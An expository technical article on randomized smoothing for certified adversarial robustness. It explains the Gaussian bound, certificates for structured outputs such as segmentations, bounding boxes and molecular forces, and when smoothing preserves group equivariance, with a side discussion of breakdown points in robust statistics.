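# Randomized smoothing of structured outputs and its equivariance to group actions

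## Randomized smoothing, structured outputs and group actions

Randomized smoothing makes a machine learning model's predictions provably stable. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs into a single prediction. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of outputs only slightly, by an amount that can be bounded, so the prediction cannot change much either. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for image classifiers, where combining the outputs means taking a vote.

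Later work extended randomized smoothing to models with more complicated outputs, such as a label for every pixel of an image or the forces on the atoms of a molecule. There are many ways to combine such a model's outputs on noisy inputs into one prediction, and the choice can affect both the prediction's stability and whether it preserves the symmetries that many of these tasks have. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A model that respects this symmetry exactly can lose it after smoothing.

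### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a panda. A network labels a photograph of the panda correctly, then gives a different answer for a second picture that looks identical to people. Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade and have not solved it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard image network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% against an attacker who can shift each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

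One common response is to train the model on adversarial examples. This often helps, but a stronger attack might still succeed, and Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks broke many empirical defenses of this kind. A certificate is a proved bound on how much a prediction can change when the input changes by at most a stated amount, so it also holds against future attacks within that limit. For a classifier, the bound is usually zero, meaning that every input within distance ε of x receives the same label as x.

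Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete. A prediction that passes the check is stable, but one that fails may be stable too. A certified prediction can also be wrong. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, stresses that smoothing guarantees only that the prediction stays constant within the certified radius.

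Other ways to obtain certificates include tracing the set of possible activations through a network layer by layer and giving the whole network to an optimization solver. These methods need access to the network's internals, and researchers often have to adapt them for new types of layers. Randomized smoothing only requires the ability to run the model.

### From a base model to a smoothed predictor

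Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, set out the method in a general form that keeps its parts separate:

1. The noise family assigns to each input x a distribution μₓ of noisy copies. The usual choice is a Gaussian centered at x, which adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
2. The base model h, which is the model one started with, runs on the noisy copies. Its outputs follow the output distribution, νₓ. The probability that νₓ gives to a set S of outputs is the probability that h sends a noisy copy of x into S.
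3. The smoothing scheme ξ turns the output distribution into one prediction.

The three parts together form the smoothed predictor f(x) = ξ(νₓ). In Cohen and colleagues' classifier, ξ picks the class with the largest probability under νₓ.

People deploy the smoothed predictor f rather than the base model h, so the certificate should concern f. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, criticize earlier certificates for numerical outputs because they bound how much the smoothed output can differ from the base model's output, which nobody uses at inference time.

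Each part can vary independently. For example, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the noise family. For each input, it finds the nearest neighbors in a dataset, computes the main directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along those directions. It then uses the standard certification procedures for classification and segmentation unchanged.

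### The Gaussian bound

Most of the certificates for Gaussian noise rest on one inequality. Take any yes-or-no event about the output of the base model on a noisy copy of the input: "the label is panda", or "the left edge of the box lies between columns 40 and 45". Suppose this event has probability p when the noise is centered at x. Then at any input x′ whose Euclidean distance from x is at most ε, the event has probability at least

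Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Cohen and colleagues proved the bound while analyzing classifiers. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) points out that the bound holds for every function of the input with values 0 and 1, so it can be used for outputs of any kind.

For example, let p = 0.9 and ε = σ/2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, the lower bound is Φ(1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78. An event that happens on 90% of the noisy copies of x therefore happens on at least 78% of the noisy copies of any input within σ/2 of x. Applying the bound to the opposite event gives an upper bound of Φ(1.28 + 0.5) ≈ 0.96.

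Nothing in the formula refers to the base model, apart from the one number p. The proof shows why. Write δ for the shift from x to x′. The noisy copies of x′ follow the same Gaussian as those of x, moved by δ. At a point z, the moved density divided by the original one is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Now imagine an opponent who may pick any base model whatsoever, provided that the event has probability p at x, and who wants the event to be as rare as possible at x′. The best plan is to let the event happen exactly where the ratio is smallest, since those points count for much at x and for little at x′. They form a half-space, that is, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The half-space with probability p at x has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) at x′. No base model can do worse than this, whatever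 its architecture or training. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the most powerful way to test one statistical hypothesis against another.

The bound can't be improved using p alone, because the half-space model might be the real one. For a particular model, though, the bound can be far too conservative. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet the bound certifies only a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

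The bound also gives a certificate for voting. If the winning class has probability p > 1/2 at x, it keeps its majority as long as the bound stays above 1/2, which holds for every ε below σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9, this radius is 1.28σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but p tends to fall because the base model's task becomes harder. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions on 49% of test images at distance 0.5, using σ = 0.25. To reach distance 3 they needed σ = 1, and certified accuracy dropped to 12%. They trained the base models on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may label noisy ones poorly.

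In practice, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Instead, one runs the model on random noisy copies of the input, counts how often the event occurs, and takes a lower confidence limit for p, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the standard setting as 100,000 runs per input with a failure probability of 0.001. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 runs and still consider that too much computation for many uses. They cut the certification step to a single run by accepting a weaker guarantee, which limits the average rate of false approvals across inputs instead of covering each input separately.

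### What makes an output structured

Structured outputs have parts or a geometry, so two of them can differ and still be close, whereas two class labels are either the same or different. Four examples will recur.

Semantic segmentation produces a pixel labeling, which assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) developed a certificate for this task in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. One natural distance between two labelings is the share of pixels on which they disagree.

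A bounding box marks where an object is. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) represents each box by the coordinates of two opposite corners and a class label. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is the area of their intersection divided by the area of their union.

In molecular simulation, a model predicts a force vector for each atom, so the output for N atoms is a table with N rows and three columns. Schuchardt and colleagues compare two such tables by subtracting one from the other and averaging the lengths of the resulting row vectors.

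In the last example, Zhang and Frank test their certificates on a network that predicts the angle by which an image of a handwritten digit has been rotated. Unlike ordinary numbers, angles wrap around at 360°, so 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart.

Kumar and Goldstein treat all such cases alike by regarding outputs as points in a metric space: a set with a distance d that is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct way). "The prediction stays the same" is then too rigid a goal. They ask instead for a certificate of the form

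d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε₂ for every x′ within distance ε₁ of x.

Fischer and colleagues explain why returning the most frequent output, which works for smoothing a classifier, fails for segmentation. If each complete labeling counts as a class, changing a single pixel produces a different class. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and each independently receives its usual label on 99.9% of the noisy copies. The complete usual labeling then appears with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 22,000 runs, although the model is almost perfectly steady at every pixel. Errors in real images are not independent, so the exact figure is only illustrative, but no labeling comes near a majority. The voting certificate above requires a winner with probability p > 1/2, so it yields no radius here.

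Chiang and colleagues note that an object detector may return the same boxes for two noisy copies but list them in a different order, so the raw outputs look completely different. The problem is worse for outputs that vary continuously, such as forces and angles, because two noisy copies will practically never give exactly the same output. Every sampled output then occurs once, and the vote is a tie among all of them.

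The solution is to consider the probability of a region of outputs, such as all force tables within distance r of a given one, rather than the probability of a single output. A region can have a large probability even if no single output in it does. Some smoothing schemes vote separately at each pixel, some take the mean or median of each coordinate, and one returns the center of a small ball that holds at least half of the output distribution. These schemes have different certificates and treat symmetries differently.

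### Groups, actions and equivariance

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. It contains an identity e, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element g has an inverse g⁻¹ that combines with g to give e. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. For example, rotating by 270° and then by 180° is the same as rotating by 90°. The rotations of three-dimensional space form a group with infinitely many elements. The reorderings of a list of N items also form a group.

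A group action specifies how each element of a group transforms the objects of a set. An element g sends an object x to g•x, where e•x = x for the identity e, and g•(k•x) = (gk)•x for all g and k. One group can act on several sets in different ways. A quarter turn moves the pixels of a square image, moves the labels of a pixel labeling in the same way, and sends an upright box (one with horizontal and vertical sides) to another upright box. It leaves a class label unchanged, which also counts as an action. A 45° turn tilts an upright box, so the group of all plane rotations does not act in this way on the set of upright boxes.

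A model h is equivariant if

h(g•x) = g•h(x)

for every input x and every g in the group. Transforming the input and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then transforming the output. Suppose a model predicts a force of (1, 0, 0) on some atom. If one turns the molecule by 90° about the vertical axis, an equivariant model predicts (0, 1, 0) for that atom. Reordering the atoms in the input should likewise reorder the rows of the force table and alter nothing else.

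Invariance is the special case in which the group does nothing to the output, so that h(g•x) = h(x). For example, a classifier that recognizes a chair from a list of points on its surface should be invariant under reordering, because the order of the points does not affect whether the object is a chair.

An isometry is a transformation g that leaves all distances unchanged, so d(g•y, g•y′) = d(y, y′) for all y and y′. Quarter turns are isometries of pixel labelings, since they move the disagreeing pixels without changing their number. Doubling every vector is not an isometry. Whether a transformation is an isometry also depends on the distance. Turning the plane by 45° preserves Euclidean distance but not the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates, which for the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) is 1 before the turn and about 1.41 after it.

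The stabilizer of an object is the set of group elements that leave it unchanged. For example, the rotations of the plane about the origin by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. All four fix the origin, so its stabilizer is the whole group, while the stabilizer of the point (1, 0) contains only the rotation by 0°. Distributions also have stabilizers, because a group element g maps a distribution to the one obtained by drawing an output and transforming it by g. Suppose a distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The rotation by 180° swaps the two points, so it leaves the distribution unchanged though it fixes neither point. The rotations by 90° and 270° move the probability to (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the distribution's stabilizer contains only the rotations by 0° and 180°.

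Many models for molecules, point clouds and graphs are equivariant by construction. But the smoothed predictor f depends on the noise family and the smoothing scheme as well as on h. Whoever builds f chooses these two separately from h, perhaps only for a strong certificate, and Schuchardt and colleagues point out that an equivariant h does not guarantee an equivariant f. What conditions must the noise and the smoothing scheme satisfy for f to be equivariant when h is?

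## What equivariance gives for robustness and consistency

In many structured tasks, requiring the prediction to stay nearly constant whenever the input moves a small distance is a mistake. The distance may be a poor measure of how much two inputs really differ, and sometimes the prediction should change. Schuchardt and colleagues illustrate these problems with a graph and a drone.

A node classifier assigns a label to every node of a graph, for example a topic to every paper in a citation network. Computers store a graph by numbering its nodes in an arbitrary order and recording which pairs share an edge. Two graphs that differ only in their numbering are isomorphic. They are the same network, so their nodes should get the same labels, but their records can be very different. Schuchardt and colleagues draw a small graph in which inserting and deleting four edges produces an isomorphic copy,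 and the number of edges that differ grows with the size of the graph. For example, in a star with 100 nodes, node 1 shares an edge with every other node. If nodes 1 and 2 swap numbers, 98 edges disappear from the record and 98 new ones appear, so the two records differ in 196 edges.

A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. The graph with no edges is only 99 deletions away from the star, so any certificate large enough to cover the renumbered star would also cover the empty graph, whose correct node labels may well be different.

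In the other example, a model predicts a trajectory from an image taken by a drone. When the drone turns, the image turns, and the predicted trajectory should turn with it, even if the camera adds some noise. A constant prediction would be wrong, but if we measure stability only by how far the prediction moves, even a perfect predictor looks unstable.

### The action-induced distance

Schuchardt and colleagues start with the inputs. They assume that the true answers of the task are equivariant under a group, and that the group acts on the inputs by isometries of an ordinary distance d, such as Euclidean distance. They then look for a new distance d̂ that meets three requirements:

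- It ignores the group: d̂(x, g•x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every group element g.
- It never exceeds the old distance: d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′). Inputs that differ only by a little sensor noise therefore remain close.
- It is the largest function with these properties. Otherwise one could set d̂ to zero everywhere.

Only one function qualifies. To see this, let γ be any function that ignores the group and never exceeds d. Then for every g,

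γ(x, x′) = γ(x, g•x′) ≤ d(x, g•x′).

Since this holds for every g, γ(x, x′) is at most the smallest value that the right-hand side can take:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g•x′).

This minimum also stays the same when x′ is replaced by k•x′, because the replacement gives the minimum of d(x, (gk)•x′), and gk runs through the whole group as g does. The minimum never exceeds d, because g may be the identity. It is therefore the largest function that qualifies, and Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance. It is the distance that remains after transforming x′ to match x as closely as possible. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) in the plane are about 1.56 apart, but their action-induced distance under rotations about the origin is only 0.2, because a quarter turn brings the second point to (1.2, 0).

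Some well-known distances arise this way. A point cloud is a list of points in space, such as the positions of atoms or of points on a scanned surface. If the group contains all reorderings, rotations and translations, the action-induced distance is the registration distance, which is the distance that remains between two clouds under the best matching of their points and the best rigid motion. For graphs, the group consists of the renumberings, and the action-induced distance is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges one must insert or delete to make one graph isomorphic to the other. The two stars have edit distance zero, and the empty graph is 99 edits away from both.

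Some action-induced distances are easy to compute. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, compares two samples of n numbers by pairing each number in one sample with a number in the other so that the largest difference within a pair is as small as possible. Sorting both samples gives the best pairing. The samples (3, 1, 2) and (2.1, 3.1, 0.9) differ by up to 2.1 in the order given, but only by 0.1 after sorting.

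Graphs have no such shortcut. Deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given value is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. Trying every renumbering is infeasible even for 100 nodes, which can be numbered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. A certificate that required computing edit distances would therefore be of little use.

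### Equivariant-robustness

The inputs within action-induced distance ε₁ of x are exactly those obtained by perturbing x to some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε₁ and then applying any group element g, which gives g•x′. It remains to decide how to compare the prediction for g•x′ with the prediction for x.

Using an action-induced distance for the outputs as well would be too lenient. It would align the two predicted trajectories as well as possible before comparing them, so a model that turned its trajectory the wrong way, or failed to turn it, would look as good as one that turned it correctly. Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo the particular transformation that was applied to the input. They call the prediction f(x) equivariant-robust if

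d(f(x), g⁻¹•f(g•x′)) ≤ ε₂

for every group element g and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε₁, where the d on the left is a distance between outputs.

Suppose the drone model predicts the direction (1, 0). We then rotate the image by a quarter turn and add some noise, and the model predicts (0.10, 0.99). Rotating this prediction back gives (0.99, −0.10), which is about 0.10 from the original. If a model still predicted (1, 0) for the rotated image, rotating that back would give (0, −1), which is 1.41 from the original.

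If the group contains only the identity, the definition reduces to the ordinary certificate. If ε₁ = 0, there is no perturbation, and ε₂ bounds the equivariance error at x, which researchers often report for models of molecules and other geometric objects. The group in the definition is the task's symmetry group, and the definition applies even if the model lacks that symmetry.

### One certificate for every transformed copy

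Proving equivariant-robustness looks much harder than proving ordinary robustness, since one has to check every group element for every perturbed input. But if f is equivariant, the extra work disappears. In that case

g⁻¹•f(g•x′) = g⁻¹•(g•f(x′)) = f(x′),

so the distance in the definition is simply d(f(x), f(x′)), whatever g is. An equivariant model's prediction is therefore equivariant-robust exactly when it has an ordinary certificate with the same ε₁ and ε₂. Schuchardt and colleagues state this as their Proposition 2.

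As a result, existing certificates for equivariant models cover more perturbations than the ones they were derived for. If a certificate for a graph network covers up to five changed edges, it also covers every graph within edit distance five, without requiring anyone to compute an edit distance. In one experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed classifiers that recognize 40 kinds of object from clouds of 1,024 points. The classifiers ignore the order of the points, so each certificate also holds for all reorderings of the perturbed cloud.

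They also certified node labels in Cora-ML, a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations. The noise deleted each edge with probability 0.8 and inserted each missing edge with probability 0.001, and the model took a vote at each node. They counted a label as certified only if it was correct and would stay with its node under any renumbering. They also let insertions and deletions have different weights in the attacker's budget. Giving insertions more weight considerably increased the share of certified labels at the same total budget, while the weight of deletions hardly mattered. This suggests that inserting edges is the more effective attack on these models. The weight of deletions did matter, however, when they classified whole graphs with a different certificate.

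Equivariance also makes predictions consistent. Two laboratories may store the same molecule in different orientations and list its atoms in different orders. An equivariant model gives both laboratories the same forces, expressed in their own coordinates. Without equivariance, the predicted forces may depend on orientation or atom order, which have no physical meaning here. An ordinary certificate usually doesn't rule this out, because a rotated molecule tends to lie far outside the certified ball.

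If f is only approximately equivariant, a weaker guarantee still holds. If f(x′) and g⁻¹•f(g•x′) are at most η apart for every g and every x′ within ε₁ of x, then by the triangle inequality f(x) is equivariant-robust with ε₂ + η in place of ε₂. Establishing η is difficult because measuring the equivariance error on some test inputs doesn't bound it for every x′ within ε₁ of x. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for almost equivariant models to future work.

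Proposition 2 needs equivariance of the model that one certifies, which here is the smoothed predictor f and not just the base model.

### The constant predictor

A predictor that returns the same output for every input has a perfect certificate, with ε₂ = 0 for every ε₁. *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025), a paper on the limits of certificates as a security measure, describes a classifier of this kind, which gives the same class an expected vote of 0.75 for every input. The Gaussian bound then certifies every input with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67σ, although most of the predictions are wrong.

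Equivariance can rule out constant predictors. Suppose the task is to locate an object, so that shifting the scene by a vector t should shift the answer by t. For a predictor with constant output c to be equivariant, c would have to equal c + t, which is false unless t is zero. The predictor also isn't equivariant-robust for any ε₂, because undoing the shift gives c − t, which is ‖t‖ away from c, and t can be arbitrarily large.

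The same symmetry limits how strong a certificate can be. If the input is a list of N points, shifting all of them by t moves the input by √N‖t‖ and moves a translation-equivariant predictor's output by ‖t‖. Such a predictor therefore cannot have an ε₂ smaller than ε₁/√N.

However, the argument only works if the group moves every possible output. A model that always outputs c is equivariant whenever g•c = c for all g. The group leaves class labels fixed, so every constant classifier is invariant, and equivariance doesn't exclude the example of Cullen and colleagues. It also doesn't exclude a model that predicts zero force on every atom, because rotating the molecule or reordering its atoms leaves a table of zeros unchanged. This model is useless, yet perfectly robust and equivariant. The same is true of a segmentation model that labels every pixel "road", if the group consists of quarter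 turns.

### Breakdown points

The constant predictor appears much earlier in statistics, including in *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), which studies how much bad data an estimator can tolerate. A location estimator, such as the mean or the median, takes a sample or a distribution and returns a typical value. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, because replacing one number is enough. For the median it is about 1/2. A constant estimator never moves, and its breakdown point is 1 by convention.

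A smoothing scheme is an estimator of this type, since it turns an output distribution into a single output. Under Gaussian noise, moving the input by a distance ε changes the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, which is less than 1/2 if ε is below about 1.35σ. Within that distance, the output of a smoothing scheme with breakdown point 1/2 moves by a bounded amount, even if the base model's outputs are unbounded.

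Davies and Gather prove that no translation-equivariant estimator has a breakdown point above 1/2, and Oja (2005) gives a short version of the proof in a reply. For a sample with an even number of values, adding c to every value in the first half gives one corrupted sample, and subtracting c from every value in the second half of the original gives another. The first corrupted sample is the second shifted by c, so by equivariance their estimates differ by exactly c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more away from the original estimate. Since c can be arbitrarily large, corrupting half the data is enough to break the estimator.

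For other groups, the theorem gives the upper bound (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the data that a transformation can leave in place while its repetition pushes every possible estimate arbitrarily far. A translation moves every point, so Δ = 0. For measures of spread, the transformations stretch the number line around some point, and data at that point do not move. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven numbers, five of which equal 1.3, so Δ = 5/11 and the upper bound is 3/11. The median distance of the data from their median, a common measure of spread, falls short of this bound. Changing one more number to 1.3 makes six of the eleven equal, and the measure drops to zero, which counts as breakdown.

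An estimator that isn't equivariant can easily reach a breakdown point of 1. He (2005) takes any location estimator and clips its result to the interval from −n to n, where n is the sample size. The new estimator never leaves this interval, so it never breaks down. But given 20 measurements close to 1,000, it returns 20. Davies and Gather know of no problem in which one can show, without using equivariance, that all reasonable estimators have breakdown points below 1.

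Accuracy does not replace equivariance. The corresponding requirement in statistics is consistency, which means that the estimator gives the right answer for data that follow the assumed model. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explain that consistency is weaker than equivariance because it constrains an estimator only near the assumed model and leaves one free to define it as one likes elsewhere, whereas equivariance links distributions that lie far apart. Similarly, accuracy is an average over labelled test inputs, while equivariance is a condition on every input and requires no labels. Both are needed, since equivariance alone does not rule out a model that always predicts zero force.

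The replies dispute whether a constant estimator should count as robust. Genton and Lucas (2005) would say that an estimator has broken down once it no longer conveys useful information about the clean data. Under this definition, which doesn't require a group, a constant is broken from the start. They were thinking of time series, where a single huge outlier can drive the usual estimate of the dependence between successive values to zero. Because zero is in the middle of the possible range, this failure does not count as breakdown under the standard definition. Tyler (2005) suggests a related change, under which an estimator breaks down when it can be driven to the boundary of its possible values.

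Davies and Gather reject the idea in their rejoinder. Adding a tiny data-dependent term to a useless estimator makes it pass Genton and Lucas's test without making it any more useful. They also defend the standard definition, arguing that the size of the error is what matters, and give an example from insurance. German insurers have to use life expectancies fixed by law. If the figure for men were always 75, it would carry no information about the insurers' own data but would do no great damage. A figure of 65 would do great damage because it is far from the truth.

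In statistics, as with forces, an estimator can be equivariant and still ignore the data. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Swapping "yes" and "no" reverses the sign of every weight, and changing the units rescales the weights, but neither changes weights that are all zero. Davies and Gather note that always estimating zero is therefore equivariant and has a breakdown point of 1.

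Tyler also objects that the theorem assumes estimates can be infinitely far apart, which is impossible for directions because they are never more than 180° apart. In *Addendum to the Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"* (2006), Davies and Gather propose a different definition for such cases, in which breakdown occurs when the corrupted data no longer have a well-defined equivariant estimate. If half of a distribution of directions in the plane is replaced by its opposite, a half turn leaves the result unchanged. An equivariant estimate would then have to equal its own opposite, which no direction does. Corrupting half the data is therefore always enough to cause breakdown.

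Hampel (2005), who introduced the breakdown point in 1968, objects that requiring equivariance can reduce robustness too much. Some estimators of location in several dimensions are equivariant under all affine transformations, which include stretching and shearing as well as rotation. Hampel recalls a 1976 result that limits well-behaved estimators of this type to a breakdown point of about one divided by the dimension. Researchers reached 1/2 only with estimators that Hampel calls "pathological". In practice, Hampel would rather give up exact equivariance, because gross errors often affect single coordinates and so don't share the symmetry of the ideal model. Davies and Gather reply that outliers don't always show up in single coordinates, and that finding the hidden ones seems to require some sort of equivariance.

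How much robustness is lost by requiring equivariance depends on the group. The geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data, has a breakdown point of 1/2 in any dimension. It isn't equivariant under stretching, but it is equivariant under translations and rotations because these leave distances unchanged. Equivariance to the isometries that matter in molecules and point clouds therefore doesn't require the loss of robustness that Hampel described.

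### Whether the task has the symmetry

All of this assumes that the task is equivariant, which one has to know in advance. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A rotation-invariant digit classifier must give both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them, and a certificate for one would also cover the other. Schuchardt and colleagues contrast this with finding cell nuclei in microscope images, where the image's orientation has no meaning.

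Allowing only small rotations doesn't fix the digit example, because a group that contains a rotation by 15° also contains that rotation repeated twelve times, which is a half turn. Tolerating slight tilts is a sensible requirement, but slight tilts don't form a group, so a limited range of angles needs a separate certificate.

Rotating an image by anything other than quarter turns requires interpolation, or estimating color values between pixels, which can make a model that is equivariant in theory only approximately equivariant in practice. Schuchardt and colleagues also acknowledge that models without built-in equivariance, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks. Requiring exact equivariance for those tasks could reduce accuracy. This is less of a problem for molecules, point clouds and graphs, where equivariant models are already the standard choice.

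### Whether the certificate matches the threat

Cullen and colleagues argue that the way researchers now present certificates may give users a false sense of security. Equivariance addresses some of these objections.

Most certificates cover only a norm ball around the input, and an attacker can leave that ball by rotating or shifting the input. If the transformation belongs to the group and the model is exactly equivariant, Proposition 2 extends the certificate to every rotated or shifted copy. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees introduces interpolation error, so equivariance helps there only to the extent that one can control this error.

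Attackers may also measure their changes in a different norm. A certificate that covers Euclidean distance r for an input with D numbers only guarantees protection against an attacker who changes each number by up to r/√D. The images in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments have 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, so √D ≈ 388. A radius of 0.5 then protects against changes of about 0.0013 to every color value, or a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks on image classifiers mentioned earlier changed values by up to eight steps. Equivariance doesn't help here because changing every pixel slightly isn't a symmetry of the task.

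A more basic objection is that a certificate holds around whatever input the model receives, so it can protect a wrong answer if an attacker has already altered the input. Equivariance doesn't reveal the alteration, and by Proposition 2 it extends that protection to all transformed copies of the input. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certified radii can use them to narrow their search, and therefore recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

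They accept the reply that even an incomplete guarantee makes a system safer, but think the word "guarantee" will probably lead people to neglect other defenses.

Much of this criticism assumes an attacker. Schuchardt and colleagues say their certificates for molecular forces are mainly for measurement errors and errors from earlier steps of a simulation. Nobody chooses such errors to exploit a gap between two norms, but one still has to check that they are small in the distance the certificate uses.

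## When smoothing preserves the symmetry of the base model

Schuchardt and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the smoothed predictor is equivariant if its base model, noise family and smoothing scheme all are. The base model must satisfy the usual condition, h(g•z) = g•h(z). The other two conditions involve distributions and need some notation. Let g•ν be the distribution ν transformed by g, and write μ(x) and ν(x) for the noise distribution μₓ and the output distribution νₓ.

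- The noise family is equivariant if μ(g•x) = g•μ(x) for all x and g. For example, noisy copies of a rotated molecule must have the same distribution as rotated noisy copies of the original molecule.
- The smoothing scheme is equivariant if ξ(g•ν) = g•ξ(ν) for all ν and g. If every output rotates, the prediction must rotate with them.

The proof follows a noisy copy through the predictor:

1. Let z′ be a noisy copy of g•x, and let z be a noisy copy of x. Because the noise family is equivariant, z′ has the same distribution as g•z.
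2. It follows that h(z′) has the same distribution as h(g•z).
3. Because the base model is equivariant, h(g•z) = g•h(z).
4. By definition, h(z′) follows ν(g•x) and h(z) follows ν(x). Steps 2 and 3 therefore give ν(g•x) = g•ν(x).
5. Because the smoothing scheme is equivariant, f(g•x) = ξ(ν(g•x)) = ξ(g•ν(x)) = g•ξ(ν(x)) = g•f(x).

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the noise or the type of output, except that the transformations must be measurable so that the probabilities exist. The scheme can return a different type of object than the base model does, such as a label instead of a list of class scores, as long as the group acts on both. The proof applies to exact distributions, and a predictor that estimates them from random samples adds error.

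The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Step 5 applies the scheme only to output distributions that occur, whereas the proposition requires ξ(g•ν) = g•ξ(ν) for every distribution. For example, the coordinatewise median does not commute with rotations in general. But if the base model in the plane is h(x) = 2x and the noise is Gaussian, every output distribution is a Gaussian centered at 2x. The coordinatewise median then gives f(x) = 2x, which is equivariant under all rotations about the origin.

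Smoothing can preserve the symmetry even when the noise violates the condition. Suppose the group swaps the two coordinates of x, the base model is h(x) = x₁ + x₂, and we add standard normal noise to x₁ only. Swapping the coordinates of a noisy copy moves the noise to the other coordinate, so the noise family isn't equivariant. But the output is normal with mean x₁ + x₂ and variance 1 both before and after the swap, so any smoothing scheme gives an invariant predictor.

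This works only because of the particular base model. A model that returns its input unchanged is equivariant, and its output distribution is the noise distribution. So the noise family must be equivariant if ν(g•x) = g•ν(x) is to hold for every equivariant base model.

One can check the noise and the scheme separately and then combine them freely. The certificates of the common smoothing schemes need only upper and lower bounds on the probability of an event at a perturbed input. Schuchardt and colleagues explain that one can replace the Gaussian bound with the corresponding bound for another noise family and leave the rest of the certificate unchanged.

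### A quarter turn that flips the vote

Noise can destroy a symmetry. Suppose, for example, that the base model assigns a point in the plane to class 1 if its distance from the origin exceeds 1.6, and to class 0 otherwise. This model is invariant under all rotations about the origin. We now smooth it by adding standard normal noise ε to the first coordinate only and taking a majority vote over the outputs.

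At (1.5, 0), a noisy copy is (1.5 + ε, 0). It belongs to class 1 if ε > 0.1 or ε < −3.1, which has probability 0.46, so class 0 wins. At (0, 1.5), a noisy copy is (ε, 1.5). Its distance from the origin exceeds 1.6 if ε² > 1.6² − 1.5² = 0.31, or |ε| > 0.557, which has probability 0.58, so class 1 wins. Rotating the first point by a quarter turn gives the second and changes the prediction, even though the base model and the vote are both invariant.

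The ordinary certificate is still correct. At (1.5, 0), class 0 has probability 0.54, so the Gaussian bound guarantees that it remains the prediction for shifts of up to about 0.1 along the first axis. But the guarantee doesn't carry over to the rotated point, because Proposition 2 requires an equivariant smoothed predictor. Adding standard normal noise to both coordinates restores the symmetry, since class 1 then has probability 0.60 at every point at distance 1.5 from the origin.

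### Which symmetries common noise families keep

Additive noise turns x into x + ε, where ε has the same distribution for every x. If a group element translates x by a fixed vector t, adding noise before or after the translation gives x + t + ε, so additive noise is always equivariant under translations. If a group element instead multiplies x by a matrix A, adding noise first gives Ax + Aε, while adding it afterward gives Ax + ε. These have the same distribution exactly when Aε is distributed like ε, that is, when A leaves the noise distribution unchanged.

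If the noise acts on each component of the input independently and by the same rule, it is equivariant under every group that permutes the components, because permuting the input only permutes the independent draws. Such groups include reorderings of the points in a cloud and quarter turns of a square image, which move each pixel to another pixel's place. The noise distribution can be Gaussian, uniform or anything else. Such noise need not be equivariant under other rotations. For example, Laplace noise, which people use for ℓ₁-norm certificates, has a density in the plane that depends on |ε₁| + |ε₂|, and a 45° turn doesn't preserve this sum.

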